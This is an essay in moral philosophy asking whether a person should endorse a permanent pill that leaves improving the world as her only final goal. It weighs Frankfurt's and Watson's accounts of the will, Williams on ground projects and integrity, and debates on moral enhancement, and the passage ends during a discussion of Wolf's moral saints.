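# Would you endorse a pill that made you care only about improving the world?

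## The pill, where the question arose, and what endorsing it could mean

The pill that makes a person care only about improving the world is a thought experiment about motives. An aid worker wants fewer children to die of malaria, but she also wants her colleagues' admiration, a warm flat, and a husband who loves her. Someone offers her a pill that would remove all of these wants except the wish for a better world. Would she endorse taking it?

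Saying yes seems to mean that she regards the altruistic wish as her real will and her other wants as interference, while saying no seems to mean that those wants are part of what she values. Because the change is so large, the answer may also depend on whether the woman who wakes up the next morning is still the aid worker or someone else with her memories and job.

### A quarrel about prestige

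The offer came up in 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, in the comments on an essay about self-deception. The essay, Kaj Sotala's *The curse of identity* (2011), describes two of his own failures and one near miss. One failure was his time as spokesman for the Finnish Pirate Party, which he had helped to found. Members liked his writing and elected him, but he was a poor choice, since he hated talking to strangers on the phone and tended to start a sentence two or three times over. He also had to give statements to reporters ten seconds after their calls woke him. He eventually handed most of the work to other people, but by then he had done what he called noticeable damage to the cause.

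Sotala had thought he was working for the party's success. Looking back, he concluded that his brain had "automatically and invisibly re-interpreted" that goal as doing something that looked like prestigious work for a cause, which being the spokesman achieved well enough. He saw the same pattern in charities that cannot find people for dull but necessary jobs, and in people who want to be writers but do not want to write. He did not think resolve was a reliable cure, because someone who picks the least prestigious job to prove that prestige does not matter to them is still choosing based on the story they can tell.

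All of this rests on introspection after the fact, and one commenter doubted the diagnosis. The commenter argued that wrecking your own cause is hardly prestigious, so perhaps people's trouble is that they seek prestige badly. Sotala replied that what counts is what the person regards as prestigious, whatever others think. The commenter also suggested pursuing prestige and world-saving together, and suspected that fighting one's own wish for prestige would end badly "in the absence of powerful self-modification technologies". A pill would be such a technology, and two people later in the thread said they would take one.

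The first commenter was answering a sceptic who had asked how anyone could know they had large-scale goals that did not show in their behaviour. The commenter replied that they would take a pill that made them "effectively have that goal, in a way that was compatible with a livable life". The second went further, writing that evolution had given them conflicting goals and that they subconsciously valued status, but that they would take a pill that made them "care entirely about making the world better and nothing else". They added that evolution "definitely did not give me a coherent volition" (roughly, a will whose parts agree), so they had worked out for themselves which parts of the human design were counterproductive.

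Somebody then asked whether this commenter would sign up for torture so that others could avoid dust specks, alluding to a stock puzzle on the site that weighs the torture of one person against a barely noticeable speck in the eye of each of a vast number of people. The commenter said yes, and suggested that a pill causing pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition in which people feel pain but do not find it distressing, would be a better analogy. The commenter didn't explain why, but the point is probably that the person in the torture question minds her own suffering as much as ever and submits to it anyway, whereas a person who had really stopped caring about herself would not mind it in that way.

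These remarks are weak evidence of what anybody would do, because both writers declared their devotion to readers who were likely to admire it, under an essay about the temptation to do exactly that. PJ Eby, whose comment on procrastination Sotala had used as an epigraph, found it ironic that most of the thread consisted of status-seeking arguments, or of people showing how hard they were trying to overcome the problem by agreeing that it was serious. The remarks are more useful as descriptions of three different drugs.

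### Strengthening, replacing, detaching

Suppose the aid worker has to choose between giving a keynote speech and spending the week in a warehouse where mosquito nets are rotting, and she knows the nets matter more.

The *strengthening pill* makes her act on her altruistic goal and leaves her other goals in place. She goes to the warehouse and is sorry to miss the speech. In a week when the choice makes little difference, she gives the speech and enjoys it. This is close to what the commenter who wanted a livable life asked for.

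The *replacing pill* permanently removes everything she wants for its own sake except improving the world. She goes to the warehouse and is not sorry, because she no longer has any wish that the applause would have satisfied. The same is true if the week includes her wedding anniversary.

After the *detaching pill* she still feels and recognises the wish to be on the stage, but it neither troubles nor motivates her. The asymbolia remark concerned only pain, which is a sensation. Extending it to the desires for status, comfort and love is a further step, and it is not obvious that something that never motivates a person is still a desire.

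All three drugs produce the same conduct in the week of the rotting nets, which may be why they are easy to confuse. But endorsing the strengthening pill commits her to very little. She keeps her marriage and her pleasure in a warm flat, and loses only some chances to enjoy them. With the replacing pill, she would no longer want any of these things for their own sake. That pill also makes the condition about a livable life hard to apply, because a life without love might seem unbearable to her before she takes it and perfectly livable afterward.

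Accepting the replacing pill doesn't imply accepting the strengthening pill either. Someone worn out by wanting incompatible things could accept the replacing pill for the sake of peace but refuse the strengthening pill, because it would make her act well while she still longed for the stage. Her choice between the replacing and detaching pills depends a good deal on what she thinks love is. If she thinks that loving her husband consists partly in missing him when he is away, she may be willing to keep that feeling without it affecting what she does, but unwilling to lose it. Another woman might find a love that didn't affect what she did worse than no love at all.

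The aid worker's offer is of the replacing pill, and "the pill" without an adjective means that one.

### What the pill takes away

A *final goal* is something a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The pill removes every final goal except improving the world, but a person who takes it may still do things that used to serve the other goals. The aid worker will keep cultivating a good reputation if it brings in donations. She will eat, sleep and heat the flat, because exhausted people make mistakes with malaria drugs. She may even stay married if that keeps her steady, though her husband could reasonably object to her staying for that reason.

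It can be hard for an observer to tell a final goal from a means. Sotala wrote in the thread that he had been struggling to study mathematics because he had come to see it as the most prestigious field. He said he would now rather do what he was comparatively good at, earn money, and pay more talented people to do the work he cared about. A commenter pointed out that a selfish person could announce the same plan, since money is useful for almost any purpose. The pill would settle the matter for the aid worker, because whatever she pursued afterwards would be for the world's sake.

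A *drive* is a motive that steers behaviour whether or not the person approves of it or notices it. *Urges vs. Goals* (2012), an essay that partly answers Sotala, opens with a student called Joe who prides himself on his ambition. He studies for long hours, but he doodles and looks out of the window during them, and he has never got round to reading a link about which degrees lead to the highest earnings. The essay's title compares the gap between urges and goals to the gap between what people anticipate and what they believe. The same motive can be both a drive and a final goal. If the aid worker's wish for admiration has guided her choice of projects for years without her noticing, and she wants admiration for its own sake, then it is both, and the pill removes it along with the goals she would admit to. If the pill spared the goals she hadn't noticed, they would still steer her behaviour,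 and she would be much like Joe.

A *second-order desire* is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. The aid worker has one if she wishes she cared less about applause. She can sincerely want the applause and sincerely wish she didn't at the same time. Such wishes need not be high-minded. She might want to be selfless because people admire the selfless, a trap Sotala described in the person who makes a point of taking the humblest job.

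Someone who is drawn to the pill as a way to become a saint may want to be a good person for its own sake. If so, that wish is one of the final goals the pill removes. Afterwards she would want the children to live but would no longer care about being the one who saved them.

### The terms of the offer

The aid worker takes one dose and the effect is permanent. In the thread, a commenter said that self-help already works like a pill, but one that people have to take every day and start "mysteriously forgetting" to take once it begins to move them towards a goal they do not really want to reach. The commenter who had asked for a livable life replied that they had meant a pill that needs to be taken only once. If the pill were daily, the aid worker would have to decide again every morning, and her old motives would influence her whenever the last dose had worn off. With a single permanent dose,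 she decides once, while she has all of her present wants, and cannot undo the decision if she later loses her nerve. She also cannot try the pill for a month and then return to her old self to compare.

The person offered the pill knows in advance how it will change her motives, so she cannot refuse merely because she fears side effects or distrusts the chemist. But she is as unsure how much good she will do as anyone else who sets out to improve the world, and she could end up doing less than she would have without the pill.

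The pill leaves her beliefs and abilities as they are, except that what she believes about her own motives will have to change to fit her new motives. She is no cleverer after taking it, needs as much sleep as before, and has the same opinions about malaria and about what would count as a better world. Without this condition, someone might endorse the pill only to become more competent, which hardly anyone would turn down.

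The pill is offered only to the aid worker, who would still be surrounded by billions of people with ordinary wants and so have plenty of others to help. The commenter who raised the torture question also quoted an old joke: if we are here to make others happy, what are the others here for? That question would be a serious difficulty if everybody had taken the pill and nobody wanted anything for themselves.

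### Who approves, and when

To *endorse* the pill is to approve of the change it makes in one's own goals, which is different from taking it. The aid worker might approve of the change but lose her nerve, or she might take the pill in front of an impressed audience without approving of the change. The wording in the thread, "I would take it", is strictly a prediction about behaviour, and the sceptic there told the commenter that the prediction was wrong.

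We also have to specify who approves of the pill and when. The obvious candidate is the aid worker before she takes it, but even her approval can mean two things. The exchange about a livable life began with a comment written on behalf of "that part of me" that wants large-scale goals, and Sotala wrote that he identified with the conscious parts of his mind, which often lose out to the rest. If the aid worker judges the pill by her altruistic goal alone, she only has to expect that she will do more good to approve of it. She might instead judge it by everything she now wants. Her love for her husband would then be a reason to refuse, so her approval would tell us much more about her.

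After taking the pill, the aid worker will judge it by the only final goal she has left. She will be glad she took it if it made her more useful to the world and regret it if it made her less useful. Her gladness would not show that she had been right to take it, since she would be just as glad of a pill that made her care only about status, so long as she became famous. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used imagined pills to distinguish values that are hard to separate, and one of his cases shows how approval can depend on when it is given. He would not enter a holodeck, a simulated world in which he might fall in love with something mindless, even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated. Once he had forgotten, he would presumably have no complaint, but he refused by the standards he had beforehand. Unlike the aid worker's pill, his works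 by hiding the truth, so his refusal gives her no direct reason to refuse.

Endorsement could also mean approval by an idealised version of the aid worker, the woman she would be if she knew more, had thought for longer, and had become more like the person she wishes to be. Nobody can consult this idealised self, and what she would say depends on the wishes the aid worker starts with. If the aid worker has long wished she cared less about applause but has never wished to love her husband less, her idealised self will resemble the woman who has taken the pill in the first respect but not the second.

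## The case for taking it: the altruistic goal is the one the person stands behind

An aid worker who wishes she cared less about applause has already taken sides among her own motives. The main argument for the pill starts from that fact:

1. The aid worker wants her wish for a better world to move her, and she doesn't want her wish for status to move her.
2. What a person wants to be moved by has authority over what merely moves her.
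3. So removing the rival desires carries out her own will.

On this view, taking the pill is like a drinker asking a friend to lock up her whisky, because each blocks one of the person's desires at her own request.

Premise 1 is a claim about her psychology, and it may be false of other people offered the pill. It also covers only status, but the pill takes away her love of comfort and of her husband too. Premise 2 is the philosophical claim, and a well-known defence of something like it comes from a paper about free will.

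### Addicts and status-seekers

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in the structure of their wills. Many animals want things, and some seem to deliberate about how to get them, but only people seem to have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. Frankfurt was mainly interested in one kind, the *second-order volition*, which is wanting a certain desire to be the one that leads to action. He called the desire that leads to action the person's *will*.

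A second-order desire isn't always a volition, because someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may make sure he can't if the craving arrives.

The addicts in the paper differ in their volitions. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain. He hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always fails. Both desires are literally his, but he wants the desire to refrain to win, and by forming that volition he makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. Frankfurt uses this to explain the odd claim such addicts make that a force other than their own drives them to the drug. The wanton addict has the same physical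 condition and perhaps the same conflicting desires. He may be clever about getting the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would take steps to restore it if it began to fade.

In the week when the mosquito nets are rotting, the aid worker wants to give the keynote speech and also wants to go to the warehouse. She wants the desire to go to the warehouse to prevail, but she gives the speech. Like the unwilling addict who takes the drug, she has done something she wanted to do, but her will was not the will she wanted. Frankfurt defined freedom of the will as the freedom to have the will one wants, so a pill that stopped her desire for applause from determining what she did would give her some freedom that she lacks. Premise 1 would be false of her if she were a wanton about applause, with no stake in which desire prevailed, or a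 willing status-seeker, who would be alarmed to find that praise had stopped pleasing her.

She may want to keep some of her desires and lose others. Suppose her love for her husband began to fade, and she booked a week away with him in the hope of reviving it. She would want to love him, even though she wishes she didn't care about status. Her love would then be like the craving of the willing addict, who cannot help it but has made it his own by wanting it. So the theory that supports removing her wish for applause counts against removing her love.

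David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, used second-order desires for a different purpose, to define valuing. To value something, he argued, is to desire to desire it. (He went on to define a value, roughly, as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, but his account of valuing can be examined separately.) The aid worker wants applause but doesn't want to want it, so she desires it without valuing it. She wants to get the nets to the children and also wants to have that desire, so she values getting them there. By the same test, she values her husband too.

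Frankfurt's doctor is a problem for this formula, because he desires to desire the drug but surely does not value taking it. Presumably Lewis's account should count only the desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. That would also exclude an aid worker who wants to be altruistic because people admire altruists.

### The conscious mind and the paraplegic

The LessWrong thread under *The curse of identity* reached a similar position with a rougher account of psychology. A sceptic claimed that an agent is its behaviour, so it makes no sense to say that someone does one thing while wanting another. Sotala, who sided with his conscious mind, replied that if the output of a whole mind shows what a person wants, then the output of mind and body together should show it too. But it would be odd to say that a paraplegic could walk if he wanted to, and that his not walking proves he doesn't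 want to.

This is a fair reply to someone who infers wants directly from behaviour, but it is weaker support for the pill. Paralysis is not a desire to stay still, so a treatment that restored the man's leg would give him an ability without taking away anything he wanted. The aid worker does want applause, even if she would prefer not to be moved by that desire. The comparison better supports the strengthening pill, which would let her do what she has been trying to do.

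It also doesn't explain why the conscious part should be in charge. The sceptic asked why, when a student struggles to study, we should side with the part that laments the lack of progress rather than the part that is bored and hates the work. PJ Eby, who teaches techniques for changing one's own motives, described the unconscious part as persistent but unable to think things through as the conscious part can. That is a good reason to let the conscious mind plan, but it isn't obviously a reason to let it choose the goals, since it can plan a career in pursuit of fame as carefully as one devoted to improving the world.

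Another commenter warned that anyone who doesn't let the conscious mind decide is letting evolution determine their purposes. Somebody else replied that the purposes people most want to protect also came from evolution, presumably including pity for a sick child. The commenter who wanted to care about nothing but the world conceded that a motive isn't bad merely because it evolved, and objected to the counterproductive ones. But a motive is counterproductive only relative to some goal. The love of applause gets in the way of delivering nets, but someone whose goal was fame could make the same complaint about delivering nets. Calling the love of applause the counterproductive motive assumes that the altruistic goal already takes priority, which premise 2 was supposed to establish.

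Sotala suggested a distinction that helps with premise 1. A person may genuinely prefer prestigious charity work and go on preferring it after realising why, or may want to change on finding out. He said he had sometimes stopped a particular form of status-seeking once he noticed it. So one could show the aid worker the pattern in her choice of projects and ask whether she wants to act differently. She might say yes to please whoever is asking, but this test is better than taking her word for it in advance.

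### Watson's objection

Gary Watson shared much of Frankfurt's aim but thought second-order desires could not achieve it. In *Free Agency* (1975), he pointed out that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Suppose the aid worker wants applause, wants to save the nets, and wants her desire to save the nets to prevail, but sometimes also wishes she were less of a prig about applause. Which of these desires does she stand behind? She could appeal to a third-order desire, but the same question arises about that one, and she might not care which of her higher-order desires prevails.

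Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that nothing except common sense and "a saving fatigue" stops a person from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he thought the person could stop without being arbitrary. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson found this unhelpful. If "decisive" only means that the person refuses to go any higher, the stopping point is still arbitrary. If the commitment is what makes the desire the person's own, the orders of desire don't explain it. He added that people mostly commit themselves to courses of action, and that they usually begin by asking which action is most worth doing, rather than which of their desires should move them to act.

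Frankfurt gave a better answer in a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared commitment to checking a sum. Stopping is not arbitrary when the person checking is confident that another check would give the same result. Similarly, a commitment is decisive when the person finds no remaining conflict and expects none to turn up. I think this answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes premise 1 harder to satisfy. The aid worker may well be settled in this way about applause, but she is not settled about loving her husband if she has lain awake wondering whether to give that up.

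The other way to save the argument is to base the goal's authority on something other than higher-order desires. Watson, following Plato, proposes that valuing and desiring are different sources of motivation. Judging that something is good already involves wanting it to some extent, whereas appetites and emotions make us want things whether or not we judge them good. He imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Each wants to do something they see no value in at all, rather than something whose value is outweighed by other considerations.

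For Watson, a person's values are roughly the ends and principles she would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making up a good and defensible life. He argues that these are not just more competing desires, because she can disown some of them only by judging them from the standpoint of her other values, and if she disowned them all she would have no standpoint left. This suggests a better version of premise 2: what a person judges worth pursuing has authority over what merely moves her.

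The better version raises a new problem for premise 1, because a person's conscience can be as alien to her as her appetites. Watson describes someone whose upbringing left her averse to divorce even though she no longer sees any justification for staying married. The aid worker's conviction that she ought to want nothing for herself could be like this. Perhaps a severe grandmother taught her to feel guilty about warm rooms, and she has mistaken the guilt for her real self. On calm reflection, she might decide that there is nothing wrong with a warm flat, and then the guilt would be the motive she had reason to disown.

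The argument also doesn't favour altruism as such. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance, and that people can form them capriciously. A surgeon who wants to care only about fame, and is ashamed of the pity that keeps her with unimportant patients, could use the same numbered argument to justify a pill that removes pity. If we find her pill horrifying and the aid worker's pill attractive, we are relying mostly on the thought that improving the world is a good thing to want, and little on the authority of a person's will over her desires.

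### Wanting a desire quiet and wanting it gone

The aid worker might judge that applause isn't worth pursuing, and want the desire for it to stop influencing what she does, without wanting to lose the desire. Frankfurt's doctor similarly wants to have a craving that he is determined never to act on. The aid worker might think that a little longing for the stage makes her better company, or helps her understand her more ambitious colleagues, as long as it never affects where she spends the week.

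She might also have no view about the longing. On Lewis's account, she doesn't value applause if she has no desire to desire it. But having no desire for something is different from wanting to be rid of it. I have no desire to own a canoe, but if I inherited one, I wouldn't necessarily want it taken away. So the aid worker can want applause not to move her, and can fail to value it, without wanting the pill to remove her desire for it.

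Whether the strengthening pill would satisfy her depends on why she objects to the desire. If she objects because it means fewer nets, the pill solves the problem completely, and she would have no complaint about a speech she gave in a week when no nets were at stake. If she finds the desire itself contemptible, she will want it gone even when it does no harm.

Watson describes two men who view their sexual desires differently. One believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. The other decides that celibacy will be the most fulfilling life for him, while granting that there is something to be said for sex. The first man doesn't think he gives up anything by abstaining, but the second does give something up, even if he gains more by it. An aid worker who regards all her other wants the way the first man regards his sexual inclinations could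 take the replacing pill without any loss she would recognise. If she is more like the second man, she will recognise a loss but may still think it worth bearing.

Even the second man might be persuaded to remove his desire, because an unsatisfied desire can hurt. Watson accepts that this gives a person a reason to get rid of it, whether by satisfying it or by tranquillisers and cold showers. If the celibate is never going to act on his desire, he may see little point in keeping it. But the aid worker on the strengthening pill isn't in his position, because she still gives speeches in quiet weeks and goes home to her husband, and so often satisfies her other desires.

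Removing other desires can also look attractive because nothing gentler is available. People who can't trust themselves around biscuits keep none in the house, and Sotala's experience suggests that willpower is no more reliable against the wish for prestige. If the replacing pill were the only one on offer, the aid worker might take it as the one sure way to keep the wish for applause from determining what she does. She would then see the removal as a drawback, and would no longer have a reason to accept it if she were offered the strengthening pill.

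The loss may be greater than it looks. Watson observes that some activities are worthwhile for us only because we have an appetite for them, and that we often value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. He asks us to imagine that we never felt hungry and got our nourishment from tasteless capsules. Most of us would think that something had been lost. If the aid worker values wanting an evening with her husband as well as having one, she has a reason to refuse the replacing pill that doesn't apply to the strengthening one.

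Watson's theory also makes the replacing pill hard to describe. The pill is supposed to leave her beliefs unchanged. But if she judges that loving her husband is good in itself, and if judging something good involves wanting it, the pill cannot remove the want and leave the judgment alone. Either it changes her mind about love, which the offer rules out, or she still thinks her marriage is worth having for its own sake but cannot care about it that way. Watson locates unfreedom in this kind of mismatch between what a person values and what moves her, so the pill would cure her mismatch over applause but create a new one over love. A defender could reply that judgments of value don't have to motivate, but would then need another explanation of why those judgments have authority over her desires.

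I think the argument justifies the strengthening pill for almost anyone who satisfies premise 1. It justifies the replacing pill only for someone who disowns all her other final goals, and few happily married people would say that of themselves.

### Moral enhancement

Bioethicists have discussed a less drastic version of the offer as *moral enhancement*, the use of drugs or other biomedical techniques to give people better motives. In *Moral Enhancement*, Thomas Douglas (2008) argued that it could be permissible for people to voluntarily weaken emotions that interfere with their good motives, such as aversion to certain racial groups and impulsive aggression.

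These emotions are much like the squash player's urge. A woman who notices herself flinching from black passengers on the bus, and hates it, can remove the flinch without giving up anything she values. Douglas's argument therefore extends fairly easily to a drug that weakens the aid worker's craving for applause, at least if the craving makes her decisions worse. It is harder to extend to love. Her marriage takes up time she could have spent on malaria, but so does sleep, and we wouldn't ordinarily say that either corrupts her motives.

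In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make the larger claim that human moral psychology is not equipped for problems such as global warming and weapons of mass destruction, so we should look for biomedical ways to improve it. They admit that nobody has found a drug with precise enough effects and that perhaps nobody will. Their argument depends on what would happen to the world if people's motives stayed the same, so it could apply to people who don't want to change. In an earlier paper, they suggested that safe moral enhancers should be obligatory. The aid worker's argument, by contrast, depends on her own will, so it doesn't justify giving her the pill without her consent.

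Andersson, in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, objected that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, then deficient people will have to design and supervise the improvement. A commenter on the post replied that people are better described as weak than as bad. A smoker who wants to stop may use nicotine patches, and someone who thinks she is morally weak might likewise accept a moral drug. This seems right about the aid worker, whose judgment about the nets was sound all along, but her judgment about which desires to remove may not be as sound.

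The best-known objection to moral enhancement concerns freedom. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris (2011) borrowed Milton's idea that virtue requires the freedom to fall, and argued that there is no virtue in doing what one must. After the pill, the aid worker goes to the warehouse because no other final goal competes with the nets. On Harris's view, her trip may be less admirable than it was when she had to resist the stage.

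Persson and Savulescu reply that an enhanced person would be in the same position as people who are already good. We don't think less of an honest accountant because embezzlement never tempts him, and he doesn't seem less free than his colleagues. This persuades me about the accountant, but he presumably has other wants that could tempt him into other things, while the aid worker will have no other wants.

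The aid worker is more like Frankfurt's willing addict. His will isn't free, because the craving would prevail whether or not he wanted it to. But he wants it to prevail, so according to Frankfurt he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. After the pill, the aid worker can't act from a love of applause, because she no longer has one. But if the desire she acts on is the one she wants to act on, she goes to the warehouse freely and can deserve credit for going. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the two addicts separate theories that base responsibility on control from theories that base it on whether an action expresses the person's self. Harris's objection is powerful if responsibility depends on control, but someone who accepts the case for the pill has probably already decided that self-expression matters more.

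Refusing the pill in order to stay virtuous also seems strange. If the aid worker expects the pill to save more children but declines it because she wants her good deeds to be a credit to her, she is putting her own moral standing above the children. That concern may be respectable, but it isn't the goal she was supposed to stand behind. Harris's argument is stronger if freedom is valuable apart from the credit it brings. Andersson noted in the comments that a person can stop listening to a lecture, whereas a fully effective drug offers no such choice, so the aid worker couldn't go back to wanting something else after taking the pill.

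A different objection is that goodness from a pill isn't one's own. *The Silver Pill*, a July 2025 blog post, raises it about a drug that greatly improves people's ethical reasoning and leads them to become vegan, give a lot to charity and reduce their ecological footprint. The post argues that someone who cares only about outcomes should take the drug without hesitation. But for someone who thinks morality gets its worth from reflective choice, the drug bypasses deliberation and makes later choices hollow.

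The objection is weaker against the aid worker's pill than against the silver one. The silver pill supplies conclusions that its users haven't reached, while the aid worker already wants a better world and has thought about whether to want anything else. The chemist's involvement doesn't have to take credit away from her either, since she asked for the change. Frankfurt suggests that even when someone deliberately addicts a person who didn't ask for it, both may be fully responsible for what the addict then does.

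People also accept slower kinds of outside help without thinking that the result belongs to the helper. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson described psychoanalysis as restoring a patient's freedom, by which he meant making the patient's behaviour understandable through conscious purposes rather than only through unconscious ones. Sotala wanted much the same for himself. If a therapist could achieve this through conversation, it is hard to see why a drug with the same effect would make the aid worker's later conduct any less hers.

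But the drug and the therapy may not have the same effect. What a patient learns about her motives during therapy can change her mind about which ones she wants to keep, whereas the pill would act on the opinion she held when she took it. After a year of therapy, the aid worker might decide that she enjoys applause and can be trusted with it.

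## The case for refusing it: the other desires are values too

An aid worker who decides that she enjoys applause and can be trusted with it no longer sees her wish for applause as foreign to her. Someone who refuses the pill takes the same view of nearly every desire it would remove. The aid worker visits an old school friend because she likes her. She wonders why mosquitoes bite one sleeper and not another, and would wonder even if the answer were no use to her work. She plays cards badly on Sundays, and she loves her husband. According to the refuser, she cares about these things just as she cares about the children, and the pill would destroy them. A friendship, for example, ends when one friend stops caring about the other, even if the visits continue.

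The wish for esteem is harder to defend, but a commenter on *The curse of identity* tried. The commenter asked why anyone wants to save the world, and answered that it would let people go on doing what they like, including competing for status. Sotala replied that status-seeking might be fine once people had solved every other problem, but that he was discussing the world as it is. His reply treats esteem as a pleasure that has value but currently gets in the way of solving those problems. The aid worker's wish for her husband to think well of her is hard to separate from her love for him.

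In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls telling the futurist Greg Stock that he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, even if it was more fun than science. He wanted a real discovery as well as someone to enjoy it. He was arguing against people who think only happiness is worth wanting for its own sake, and he concluded that he wants many things for their own sake, including art, love, freedom and friendship, none of which reduces to another.

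He also pointed out that a person can value something both for its own sake and as a means. Even if the aid worker would still visit her friend after the pill because company kept her steady, she now has another reason to visit, which the pill would take away.

### A thousand shards of desire

The commenter who wanted to care only about the world had judged which motives were counterproductive "based on the thousand shards of desire". The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), an essay on why evolution produced creatures who want many different things.

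Natural selection favours a gene only for leaving more copies of itself, so Yudkowsky asks why it didn't produce people who care about nothing except passing on their genes. He thinks such people are possible in principle. They would eat because they knew reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets made them less likely to reproduce. A grandmother would look after the children until she became a drain on the family's resources, and would then kill herself.

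But selection couldn't redesign brains from scratch, and people have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. Long before any animal could reason about the distant future, animals had evolved to find certain things rewarding, such as sweet food, sex and allies, because these tended to lead to offspring. When some of these animals became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards. So people want sugar, music, status and their children's company whether or not these lead to more descendants.

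Yudkowsky thinks it's good that humans evolved many desires. Having a thousand of them isn't always fun, he writes, "but at least it's not boring." If our descendants cared only about reproduction, he suggests, they would have nothing to do with the galaxies except fill them with efficient replicators. Humans also evolved tastes for novelty and complexity, which make a single obsession unsatisfying.

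Yudkowsky partly supports the commenter. He gives evolution no authority over what people should want, so the aid worker needn't keep a desire merely because selection gave it to her. He also judges some desires by others, as when he uses a taste for novelty to criticise an obsession with reproduction. But he is glad that people have many final goals, and the pill would leave the aid worker with one. The commenter would be using many desires to justify removing all but one of them.

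A defender could reply that improving the world is a much better obsession than copying genes. A future full of replicators is dreary because nobody in it enjoys anything, whereas the aid worker might help bring about a future full of music and card games. One single-minded woman wouldn't make that future boring. This seems right, so the essay is a stronger argument against giving everybody the pill than against giving it to her.

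The refuser can still ask why card games are worth providing for other people if the aid worker's own are worth nothing. The defender will presumably say that hers are worth as much as anyone's, but that playing them means giving up too many nets. The defender would then be conceding the refuser's first point, that the pill destroys something of value, and they would still disagree about whether the extra nets justify the loss.

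Yudkowsky doesn't object to pills that change what people value. In a separate discussion of morality, he said that if brain damage impaired his ability to care about others, he would take a pill to repair it. But that pill would add a concern to the ones he already had.

### Something to live for

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a further reason for keeping the other desires. They may be why a person wants a future at all. Many desires are conditional on being alive. The aid worker would rather not have toothache next week if she is alive then, but avoiding toothache gives her no reason to stay alive. Wanting to see a daughter grow up does give a person a reason to stay alive, and Williams called desires of this kind *categorical*.

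For Williams, a *ground project* is a categorical desire, or a set of them, that is closely bound up with a person's existence, gives her life meaning and carries her into the future. The chapter *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* adds to this summary that such a project may conflict radically with morality. People usually have several projects that work together, so losing one needn't leave them with nothing to live for. In *Persons, Character and Morality*, an essay in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*, Williams wrote that "the propelling concerns may be of a relatively everyday kind", and that a good sign that a life has a point is that the person never asks whether it does.

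The aid worker's husband and her Sunday card game may therefore be part of what makes her want to go on living. Williams thought it could be unreasonable to expect someone to give up, for the sake of the impartial good, the things that give her an interest in living.

But he also said that ground projects can be altruistic and can require self-sacrifice. The fight against malaria is probably one of the aid worker's projects, and it would survive the pill, so she would still have something to live for. She would have less to live for at eighty-five, when she was too frail to help anyone. She might still have wanted to play cards if she hadn't taken the pill, but now her only reason to go on living would be that her own life is a small part of how well the world is going, and she might think her care cost more than it was worth. Her position would be uncomfortably close to that of Yudkowsky's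 imaginary grandmothers.

Williams's other argument concerns *integrity*, roughly the idea that a person's actions should come from what she believes in most deeply. His example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) is George, an unemployed chemist with young children, who could take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much welfare they produce, would probably tell him to take it. Williams objected that this treats George's convictions as one more item in a calculation, although they are what his life is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to understand how moral theorising can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects.

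After taking the pill, the aid worker would not have George's problem. He would have to go to work each day against convictions he still held, but she would have no competing project left to betray. So if the pill threatens her integrity, it does so when she swallows it, while she still loves her husband and is treating that love as an obstacle. If she has built her life around fighting malaria and regards her marriage as a comfort, Williams's argument gives her little reason to refuse. But if she has built it around both, taking the pill would mean acting on one of her deepest commitments to destroy the other.

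One reply to Williams is that integrity can rest on a mistake. Elizabeth Ashford argued in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000) that the integrity worth having requires a person's picture of herself to fit the facts, including what she owes other people. An aid worker who thinks of herself as someone who cares about sick children can't protect her integrity by ignoring how many more she could save. She may therefore have to change how she lives, but it doesn't follow that she has to stop wanting to live differently.

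Peter Railton answered Williams differently in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He described a model husband, John, whose friend praises the care he takes of his wife, Anne. John explains that people should help where they are well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might understandably be hurt. Railton argued that someone who wants the best consequences can instead love his wife directly, and would change his way of life only if he came to think that another would be better overall. This is a good defence of consequentialism, but not of the pill, which would turn the aid worker into John. Her husband would have the same complaint as Anne, except that his wife used to love him in the ordinary way and chose to stop.

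### Two kinds of saint

In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf doubted that it is sensible to aim to be as good as possible. She defined a moral saint as someone as morally worthy as a person can be, and said that a commitment to improving the welfare of others, or of society, would have to dominate such a person's life. She was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. After the pill, the same commitment would dominate the aid worker's life because nothing else would compete with it.

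Wolf's first complaint is that moral virtues in such an extreme form leave little room for any others. Sider's *Wolf on Moral Saints* labels this "crowding out". Someone who spends all her time feeding the hungry can't also read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand. Wolf also thought saints would have to be so nice that they would be dull or humourless. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) explain this by saying that we like Han Solo better than Luke Skywalker.

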